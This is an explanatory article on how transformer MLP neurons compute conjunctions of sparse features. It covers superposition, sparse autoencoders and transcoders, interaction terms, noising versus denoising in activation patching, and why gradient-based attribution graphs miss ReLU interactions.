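# How MLP layers compute conjunctions of sparse features, and what linear attribution graphs miss

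## Background: features, MLP layers and the tools that trace them

A transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models, alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, while MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. An MLP layer can respond to two properties of the input together in a way that neither property produces alone. Such a response is a conjunction, the neural counterpart of a logical AND. Even simple tasks such as addition need conjunctions, because the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of both numbers.

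Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal steps produce a network's output. Many of its methods break a model's activity into many parts and assign each part an additive share of the effect on what comes later. Conjunctions are hard for these methods to handle because the effect of a conjunction does not split into one share per property.

### The residual stream and the layers that use it

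A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. At one token position, one attention layer followed by one MLP layer changes the stream $x$ as follows:

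$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

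An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the stream, adds a constant (the bias), passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and adds a multiple of its own output direction to the stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\, v_j$$

Here $w_j$ contains the read-in weights of neuron $j$, $b_j$ is its bias and $v_j$ contains its write-out weights. The expression in brackets is the neuron's pre-activation. The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The rest of the formula is linear, so without $\sigma$ the layer's response to two changes in $x$ would always equal the sum of its responses to each change alone, and the layer could not compute any conjunction.

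An attention head works across positions. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ extracts a value vector from the stream at position $j$, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much of that value reaches position $i$, and $W_O$ writes the result into the stream there. The model computes the attention weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$ it can draw on, then normalizing the scores to sum to one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions is separable from the content that moves. The head is a linear map if an analyst holds the attention weights fixed, but not if they may change with the input. Models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, and analysts often hold that scaling fixed too.

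### Features as directions, and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the model represents as a direction in its activations. If the features present have strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ and directions $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is roughly $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \ldots$. An early hint of this structure came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

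A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more than $m$ neurons write to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the upstream neurons outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

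*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of how superposition works and when it fails. Three unit vectors, one for each of three features, lie in a plane at angles of 120°, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU removes the two negative values, so the readout is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features register at half their true strength. If all three are present with equal strength, the vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from an empty one.

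Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time. This matters especially for conjunctions, because they involve features occurring together, which is when overlap between their representations causes interference.

The ReLU is essential too. Shi and colleagues also consider two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of the variation in both, but the best linear readout leaves half of it unexplained however rare they are.

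*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that training produces such arrangements. The researchers trained small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then recover them. When the layer had two dimensions and the five features often occurred together, the network represented the two most important features on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. In their wider experiments, networks trained on sparser features represented more features than they had dimensions, at first by arranging them in opposed pairs. The researchers thought it "very unclear" how much of this carried over to real networks.

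Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated features, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The features still don't interfere with each other, because their directions are perpendicular.

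### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The feature directions of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions. It computes a long vector $z = \sigma(Uh + b)$, whose entries are mostly zero, and then a reconstruction $\hat{h} = Dz + c$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $D$ is that latent's direction. Training minimizes the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active latents low.

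Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and argued that the typical latent was interpretable. Dictionaries have since grown to tens of millions of latents.

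A latent is meant to represent one feature, but training does not guarantee that it does. Shi and colleagues describe a failure relevant to conjunctions. When two properties often occur together, an SAE can represent the pair with one active latent instead of two. The sparsity pressure alone can therefore produce a latent for a combination that the model stores as two independent features. A latent that is active only on "A and B" is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the model computes "A and B".

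An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model. It gives no account of how an MLP layer turns the features in its input into the features in its output, because the path between them runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder addresses this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained networks of nearly the same form as an SAE on a different target: given the input of an MLP layer, predict that layer's output. With $z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and $\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$, the training loss is

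$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

where the last term sums the latent activations and so rewards sparsity. Once the transcoder stands in for the layer, the direct contribution of a latent to the pre-activation of a latent in a later layer is a product of two numbers. One is the earlier latent's activation on the current input. The other is the dot product of the earlier latent's output direction with the later latent's input weights, and it stays the same for every input.

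Dunefsky and colleagues motivate this with a case where an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a latent after the MLP. The experiment does not show whether English surnames would also activate the latent, or whether it could stay off on other prompts with a Polish surname, as would happen if it also required another feature.

The fixed number describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoder is accurate. Studies disagree about how accurate transcoders are. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least on par with SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the paper on Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, found them worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

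Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

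### Which latents are active

Different SAEs and transcoders use different rules to turn pre-activations into activations. If four latents have pre-activations 1.4, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, ReLU keeps every positive value, so three latents are active. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) illustrates this rule with a threshold of 1, which would leave only the latent at 1.4 active here. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, so $k = 2$ leaves 1.4 and 0.8.

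The choice of activation function makes a modest difference to reconstruction quality. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU to SAEs, reports that JumpReLU reconstructions are at least as faithful as those of TopK at equal sparsity, and that the latents are similarly interpretable. The choice matters more for studying conjunctions. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, whereas under TopK a latent can also drop to zero because another one grew. Two latents may therefore appear to interact when the interaction comes from TopK rather than from the model being studied.

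### Measuring an effect and estimating it

A simple classifier may be able to predict a feature from a model's activations even though the model does not use that feature. To establish that the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene by changing the feature during a run of the model and measuring the effect on some later quantity, such as the probability of a word. Zero ablation sets the feature's value to zero, steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and patching replaces the feature's value with its value on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues mostly multiply a latent's activation by −1, which changes it twice as much as setting it to zero.

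Each measurement of this kind needs its own run. Derivatives take much less compute, because a single backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature. Multiplying a feature's slope by the size of its change estimates the effect. This estimate is exact when the output is linear in the feature, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

Consider a neuron with output $\text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$, where $z$ is the strength of a feature. At $z = 1$ the output is 1 and the slope is 2. The derivative predicts that ablating the feature lowers the output by 2, but it drops by only 1 because it cannot fall below zero. At $z = 0.4$ the neuron is off and the slope is zero, so the derivative predicts no effect from raising $z$ to 1, but the output rises by 1.

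Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs from slopes of this sort. They compare their linearized model of a prompt to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. When they checked the graphs' estimates of one latent's influence on another against measured ablations, the rank correlation was 0.72. That is high enough to make the graphs a useful guide to which single latents matter, but the check did not test what happens when two latents change together.

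### Two digits in one sum

The same team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and a parallel path finds its last digit. In the last-digit path, latents for a number ending in 6 and for a number ending in 9 feed latents for the pair, which the team likens to entries in a lookup table. The pair latents promote answers ending in 5. Suppressing either digit's latents weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95 with the 6 latents suppressed, and 91 with the 9 latents suppressed.

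Both digits clearly matter, but a latent that added equal contributions from each would also weaken if either were missing. Suppressing one digit at a time therefore cannot distinguish that latent from one that requires 6 and 9 together. The sums 36+51 and 32+59 can distinguish them, because each contains only one of the two digits and neither total ends in 5. A latent for the conjunction should be inactive on both. Ameisen and colleagues plotted their latents over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which covers such cases, but the plots describe the transcoder's latents. They do not show how the model's own neurons could produce the same response from weighted sums, or whether slopes taken at 36+59 alone would reveal that the 6 does nothing without the 9.

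## What makes a combination of features a conjunction

A latent that requires both 6 and 9 responds differently to either digit alone than one that adds their contributions. A definition of conjunction therefore has to compare the latent's responses in four cases: both features present, only the first, only the second, and neither.

### The interaction term

Let $f(x, y)$ be some quantity in the network, such as the activation of a latent or the score of a word, where $x$ and $y$ are 1 when the corresponding feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The interaction term is

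$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction term can be regrouped as $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$, which is the effect of adding $x$ when $y$ is present minus the effect of adding $x$ when $y$ is absent. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) represents the four values as heights above the corners of a rectangle. The interaction term is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four points.

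| Gate | $f(0,0)$ | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | $f(1,1)$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER (plain sum) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Any function of two such features, $x$ and $y$, equals $f(0,0) + ax + by + I\,xy$, where $a$ and $b$ are the effects of $x$ and $y$ alone. For example, OR is $x + y - xy$. Since $xy$ is the AND of the two features, $I$ is the coefficient on AND.

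In a conjunction, each feature alone has little or no effect, and the interaction term $I$ accounts for most of the difference between $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,0)$. A positive $I$ alone does not make the function an AND. If the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, then $I$ is +1, but two thirds of the joint effect is additive. A function that equals 1 only when both features are absent also has $I = +1$.

### Features that vary in strength

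Features in a network usually vary in strength, and several functions extend AND to intermediate strengths. For two features with strengths $x$ and $y$, three common choices are the product $xy$, the minimum of $x$ and $y$, and the thresholded sum $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$.

| $x$, $y$ | Product | Minimum | Thresholded sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
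| 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

All three agree whenever one feature has strength 1 and the other lies between 0 and 1, so an experiment that varies one feature and leaves the other at full strength cannot distinguish them. They differ when both features are weak or when one is unusually strong. Under the minimum, the output depends only on the weaker feature. Under the thresholded sum, the features can substitute for each other. A single feature at strength 2 produces the full output alone, so the thresholded sum is an AND only as long as neither feature gets that strong. Of the three, only the thresholded sum can be computed by a single ReLU neuron.

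The interaction term also depends on how far an intervention moves the features. Suppose a researcher lowers each feature from 1 to 0.6 instead of removing it. The thresholded sum is then 1 with neither feature lowered, 0.6 with either one lowered and 0.2 with both lowered, so its interaction term is zero. The interaction term is 0.16 for the product and 0.4 for the minimum. The thresholded sum is flat below its threshold and linear above it, so its interaction term can be nonzero only when the four points lie on both sides of the threshold.

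Tsang and colleagues give $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ as an example of a non-additive function, but whether it is additive depends on the values its inputs can take. If each input can be −1 or 1, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which is an AND. If each can be 0 or 1, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the sum of the inputs.

### Co-occurrence, specificity and redundancy

Two features can often appear in the same texts without forming a conjunction. If they always occur together, ordinary text supplies only $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,0)$. Those two values are consistent with an AND, an OR, a sum, or an output that depends on only one of the features. Measuring $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ requires interventions.

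It also matters whether the researcher intervenes on one feature or on both. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) makes this distinction for epidemiology. Effect modification concerns how the effect of intervening on one factor varies across levels of another, while interaction concerns the effect of intervening on both. Suppose that adding a "Nobel" feature raises the score of "Prize" more in texts that mention Stockholm. The Stockholm feature might contribute to this effect, or it might only occur alongside another feature that contributes. To find out, the researcher has to change the Stockholm feature too.

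A conjunction requires two features that exist separately earlier in the computation and a step that combines them. A single feature can be so specific that its description contains an "and" without being a conjunction. For example, a latent active only on the word "Wednesday" fits the description "a weekday, and in the middle of the week", but the model can read this feature directly from the token's embedding, without combining a weekday feature with a mid-week feature.

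Redundancy is the opposite of conjunction, since either feature alone is enough to produce the output, which makes the gate an OR, as the table of gates shows. It is easy to mistake for conjunction because removing either feature alone changes nothing, while removing both destroys the output. This can suggest that the features "only matter together".

Real models contain partial versions of this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup attention heads, which take over part of a task when a researcher disables the head that normally does it. The paper cites a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. If the main head contributes $X$, and the backup contributes $0.7X$ only when the main head is disabled, the interaction term is $X - X - 0.7X + 0 = -0.7X$.

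In a conjunction, $I$ has the same sign as the joint effect, so the two signs have to be compared. Tsang and colleagues discuss the words "bad" and "awful" in a review. Both lower the predicted sentiment, but their interaction is positive. This happens if, say, each word alone lowers the score by 1 and both together lower it by 1.5, which gives $I = -1.5 + 1 + 1 = +0.5$. The positive sign here means that the words are partly redundant.

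### Adding features and removing them

A researcher can start with both features absent and add them, or start with both present and remove them. The table gives the change in output for each gate.

| Gate | Add one | Add both | Remove one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| OR | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| XOR | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

In every row, the joint change minus the two single changes gives the same $I$ from either starting point, so the starting point doesn't matter if you measure all four values. It matters a great deal in most searches for the important parts of a network, because they change one part at a time. For an AND, adding one input when both are off has no effect, while removing one when both are on has the full effect. The reverse is true for an OR.

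Patching between two prompts uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring either input alone leaves the other corrupted.

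If the corrupted prompt were instead "Nobel" followed by a random word, restoring "Peace" alone would be enough to bring back "Prize", because the prompt would already contain "Nobel". Patching between two prompts cannot show that an effect depends on a feature they share.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out which gate inputs noising and denoising recover. Both recover all inputs of ADDER gates, but only noising recovers all inputs of AND gates, and only denoising recovers all inputs of OR gates.

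The failure on OR gates was already known. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a one-layer toy transformer in which an MLP computes the OR of two attention heads' outputs as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. They then tried three search methods on it, and none found both heads:

- ACDC, which removes connections one by one if their removal makes little difference, kept one head. It could discard whichever head it tested first, and the other then became essential.
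- HISP, which ranks components using gradients, found neither head. With both heads active, the ReLU is in its flat region and the gradient is zero.
- Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components, found one head and added several unnecessary parts.

Chen and colleagues use the asymmetry to label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection changed little, and removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

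The single-removal result for OR follows partly from the definition, since a connection is labeled OR only if noising does not detect it. Comparing one removal with two gives better evidence, because the effects of single removals do not determine the outcome.

The labels also depend on how large an effect must be to count. If a gate outputs 0 with no inputs, 0.3 with either input alone and 1 with both, adding the first input raises the output by 0.3, and removing one of the two lowers it by 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.5, only noising finds the inputs, so the gate counts as an AND. With a cutoff of 0.2, both methods find them, so it counts as an ADDER. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping equal numbers of connections from noising and denoising, but the mix of gates still varied with the search method. ACDC returned roughly equal numbers of the three types, while a method that learns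 masks returned far more ADDER connections.

The scheme has no category for XOR. Changing one of XOR's inputs affects the output from either starting point, so the sorting rule would label it an ADDER even though its interaction term is −2. Telling XOR from ADDER requires changing both inputs. Two later papers keep the three gates and combine noising and denoising in the same way: *CLUE* (2025), on making models unlearn information, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on changes during post-training.

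### Other features and average effects

The interaction between two features can depend on which other features are present in the prompt. For a three-way AND, the interaction between any two inputs is 1 if the third is present and 0 if it is absent. With $p$ features, each pair has $2^{p-2}$ possible combinations of the other features, which is too many to test.

Tsang and colleagues average the squared interaction between two features over only two backgrounds, one with all other features as they are in the input and one with all of them removed. They assume that important interactions rarely need a particular mixture of present and absent features. An output that required A, B and C but was blocked by D would violate this assumption. On an input containing all four, D blocks the output in the first background and C is missing in the second, so the interaction between A and B is zero in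 both. Squaring also discards the sign, which gives AND and OR the same score.

Another option is to measure effects from the average output instead of from a particular state. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the standard statistical version, which splits an output into a grand mean, a main effect for each feature and an interaction effect. Under this split, the rarer the features are, the more of their AND counts as interaction. If two independent features are each present with probability $p$, the interaction accounts for $(1-p)/(1+p)$ of the variance of their AND. That is one third when each feature is present half the time, and 98% when each is present 1% of the time.

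For an OR, the share is $p/(2-p)$, or about 0.5% when each feature is present 1% of the time. The two features then occur together so rarely that the OR is almost indistinguishable from a sum. Sparsity can therefore make a conjunction easy to detect but redundancy hard to detect.

### The scale of the output

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a token starts with log-odds of −6, and each of two features adds 3. Their effects add in log-odds but not in probability or log-probability.

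| Scale | Neither | One | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.500 | +0.41 |
| Log-probability | −6.00 | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.60 |

In probability, this looks much like an AND, because each feature alone adds less than five percentage points and both together add almost fifty. If the word had started at log-odds of 0, the same two contributions would have looked like an OR, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.953, 0.953 and 0.998 and an interaction term of −0.41. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that when a single component adds 2 to a logit, the probability can rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

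Metrics with a cutoff, such as whether the model's top answer is correct, are even more prone to this. A sum with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 looks like an AND if the answer changes at 1.5, and like an OR if it changes at 0.5.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they study combined risks. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) weigh the arguments for additive and multiplicative scales. Choosing a scale does not always solve the problem. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of those two scales.

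Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of interactions between genes and environments, gives XOR as an example, because the effect of one input changes direction depending on the other. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states that a suitable rescaling can remove any interaction that has no such reversal.

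The rescaling argument fails for an exact AND. Any strictly increasing rescaling $g$ turns the outputs into $g(0)$, $g(0)$, $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, so the interaction term is $g(1) - g(0)$, which is still positive. The argument works only if each feature has some effect alone. In the log-odds example, a single feature raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.047. This nineteenfold increase distinguishes the sum from a true AND, although it is easy to mistake for noise.

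For language models, there is good reason to measure interactions in logits rather than probabilities. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and logits are linear in the final stream apart from its rescaling. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer as the default measure. An interaction in this difference points to a nonlinear step inside the network, whereas an interaction that appears only in probabilities may come entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

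### The choice of feature directions

An interaction term also depends on which directions count as features. Take an output equal to $xy$, and describe the same activations with rotated coordinates $u = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

The right-hand side is a function of $u$ plus a function of $v$, so $u$ and $v$ do not interact. The thresholded sum becomes $\text{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,u - 1)$, which depends on $u$ alone. We can therefore describe it equally well as a conjunction of $x$ and $y$ or as a threshold on the single feature $u$.

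Only a linear output avoids this ambiguity completely, because it has no interactions in any coordinates. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) found empirically that rotating SAE features within the space they span changes how strongly they interact. A claim that a neuron computes "A and B" therefore needs independent evidence that the model represents A and B separately, for example that each occurs without the other and has its own effects elsewhere.

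### What a claim of conjunction must specify

To claim that features form a conjunction, a researcher has to specify the features, their directions and strengths, and the baseline from which the researcher adds or removes them. The researcher also has to specify the output, its scale, and the part of the network that combines the features. An interaction in the logits could come from an MLP layer, attention, the rescaling of the residual stream, or several steps in sequence. To locate it, a researcher can compute the interaction term at successive points. If two features contribute additively to a layer's input but not to its output, the layer has combined them. Path patching, which restricts a change to the route between two chosen components, can narrow the location further.

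For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", a complete claim might be that a latent for numbers ending in 6 and a latent for numbers ending in 9 activate a pair latent only when both are present. The baseline would be the same prompt with other final digits, the output would be the pair latent's activation, and the location would be the MLP layer whose input the pair latent reads.

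## How a single MLP neuron computes an AND

A ReLU neuron can compute a conjunction by adding the strengths of two features and subtracting a threshold that neither feature can exceed alone. Suppose the residual stream contains feature A with strength $x$ along direction $a$, and feature B with strength $y$ along direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A neuron with read-in weights $a + b$ receives the sum $x + y$. With a bias of −1, it outputs $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$.

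| A | B | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from this neuron to build a theory of how MLP layers compute logical functions. The layer adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream only when A and B are both present, so that vector can serve as the direction of a new feature, "A and B".

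At intermediate strengths the output is also intermediate. If both features have strength 0.6, the output is 0.2. If both rise to 0.7, the output doubles to 0.4.

The bias determines how much of the neuron's response is a conjunction. Here are the outputs and the interaction term $I$ for the same read-in weights and five different biases:

| Bias | Neither | One | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
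| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no bias, the neuron just adds the features. With a bias of −1.5, it still computes a pure AND but gives half the output, and doubling the length of the write-out vector would make up for this. Negative read-in weights produce other gates. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x - y)$ is 1 only when A is present and B is absent.

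### Interference from other features

Every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $a + b$ also contributes to the neuron's pre-activation. Suppose three other features are present with strength 1, and each has a dot product of 0.05 with $a$ and 0.05 with $b$. Each adds 0.1 to the pre-activation, so the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 0.7)$. A single feature now produces an output of 0.3, and both together produce 1.3. If the overlaps are negative instead, the threshold rises to 1.3, so a single feature produces 0 and both together produce 0.7. The interaction term is 0.7 in both cases, but positive overlaps make the neuron respond to single features when it should be off, while negative overlaps make its response to the pair too weak.

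A bias of −1.5 with a doubled write-out vector protects against the first error, because a single feature stays below the threshold as long as interference adds less than 0.5. However, the doubled vector also doubles the effect of interference when both features are present, so interference of −0.3 would lower the output from 1 to 0.4.

In trained models, many features can contribute to the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this in a 33-million-parameter language model using crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers from one set of latents. On average, the latent that contributed most to a neuron's input supplied 30% of the total absolute contribution. The other latents supplied the rest, although contributions with opposite signs partly cancel.

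This figure depends on the crosscoder as well as the model. Adding a training penalty that favored one dominant latent per neuron raised the dominant latent's share to 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The penalty treats all contributions from the other latents as interactions, but if a ReLU neuron stays above its threshold whichever latents are present, their contributions add.

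### Combining neurons with different thresholds

Two neurons can produce a sharper AND than one. Writing $s = x + y$, consider

$$4\,\text{ReLU}(s - 1.5) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(s - 1.75)$$

This is 0 up to $s = 1.5$, rises steeply, and stays at 1 from $s = 1.75$ onward. Interference of up to 0.25 in either direction does not change the output in any of the four on/off cases. The sum $\tfrac{2}{3}\text{ReLU}(s - 1) + \tfrac{2}{3}\text{ReLU}(s - 1.5)$ gives a more gradual response, reaching 1/3 at $s = 1.5$ and 1 at $s = 2$. With more thresholds, a layer can approximate any continuous function of $s$ over a limited range.

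No function of $s$ can distinguish two features of strength 1 from a single feature of strength 2. To distinguish them, the layer needs neurons that weight the features differently. For strengths that are never negative, two such neurons can compute the minimum, which separates the two cases:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - y) = \min(x, y)$$

### Smooth neurons and second derivatives

Many transformers use smooth functions instead of ReLU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several of them, including GELU and Swish. GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Swish in its standard form is $z/(1 + e^{-z})$. In the neuron above, GELU gives −0.16 with neither feature, 0 with either one and 0.84 with both, so $I$ is 0.68. With Swish, $I$ is 0.46. Larger weights bring both functions closer to ReLU. Multiplying the read-in weights and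 bias by 4 and dividing the write-out vector by 4 raises $I$ for Swish to 0.96.

The second derivative of a layer's output with respect to two feature strengths measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other grows. Let $F$ be the layer's output along some direction, and let $c_j$ be neuron $j$'s write-out weight in that direction. Let $a_{j1}$ and $a_{j2}$ be its read-in weights on features 1 and 2, and let $z_j$ be its pre-activation. With the scaling of the stream held fixed,

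$$F = \sum_j c_j\,\sigma(z_j), \qquad z_j = a_{j1} f_1 + a_{j2} f_2 + \text{terms without } f_1 \text{ or } f_2$$

Differentiating with respect to $f_1$ produces a factor $a_{j1}$, and differentiating again with respect to $f_2$ produces a factor $a_{j2}$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_1} = \sum_j c_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,a_{j1}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial f_1\,\partial f_2} = \sum_j c_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,a_{j1}\,a_{j2}$$

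A neuron therefore contributes only if it reads both features, writes to the output, and its nonlinearity is curved at its current pre-activation. For smooth functions, integrating this second derivative over both feature strengths from 0 to 1 gives exactly the interaction term $I$.

ReLU has slope 0 below its threshold and slope 1 above it, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. When both features are present, the AND neuron's pre-activation is 1, so its second derivative is 0 even though its interaction term is 1. The interaction comes entirely from the jump in slope along the line $x + y = 1$.

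*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) noted that methods based on second derivatives "fail to detect any interaction" in ReLU networks. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that averaging over nearby inputs does not help, because almost all of these derivatives are zero. Both papers smooth the network before taking second derivatives, and more recent work on image classifiers, such as *H-Sets* (2026), still does so.

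Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation and integrate second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline to the input. For the AND neuron, with a baseline where both features are absent, the score for the pair approaches 0.35 as the approximation becomes sharper. The remaining 0.65 is split between the individual features. The path raises both features together, so it never passes through the cases where only one is present.

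Torop and colleagues instead average the network's output over random noise added to its input, and estimate the second derivative of that average. For the AND neuron with both features present, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature gives a second derivative of 0.21. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is practically zero, because the noise almost never moves the neuron's input as far as the threshold.

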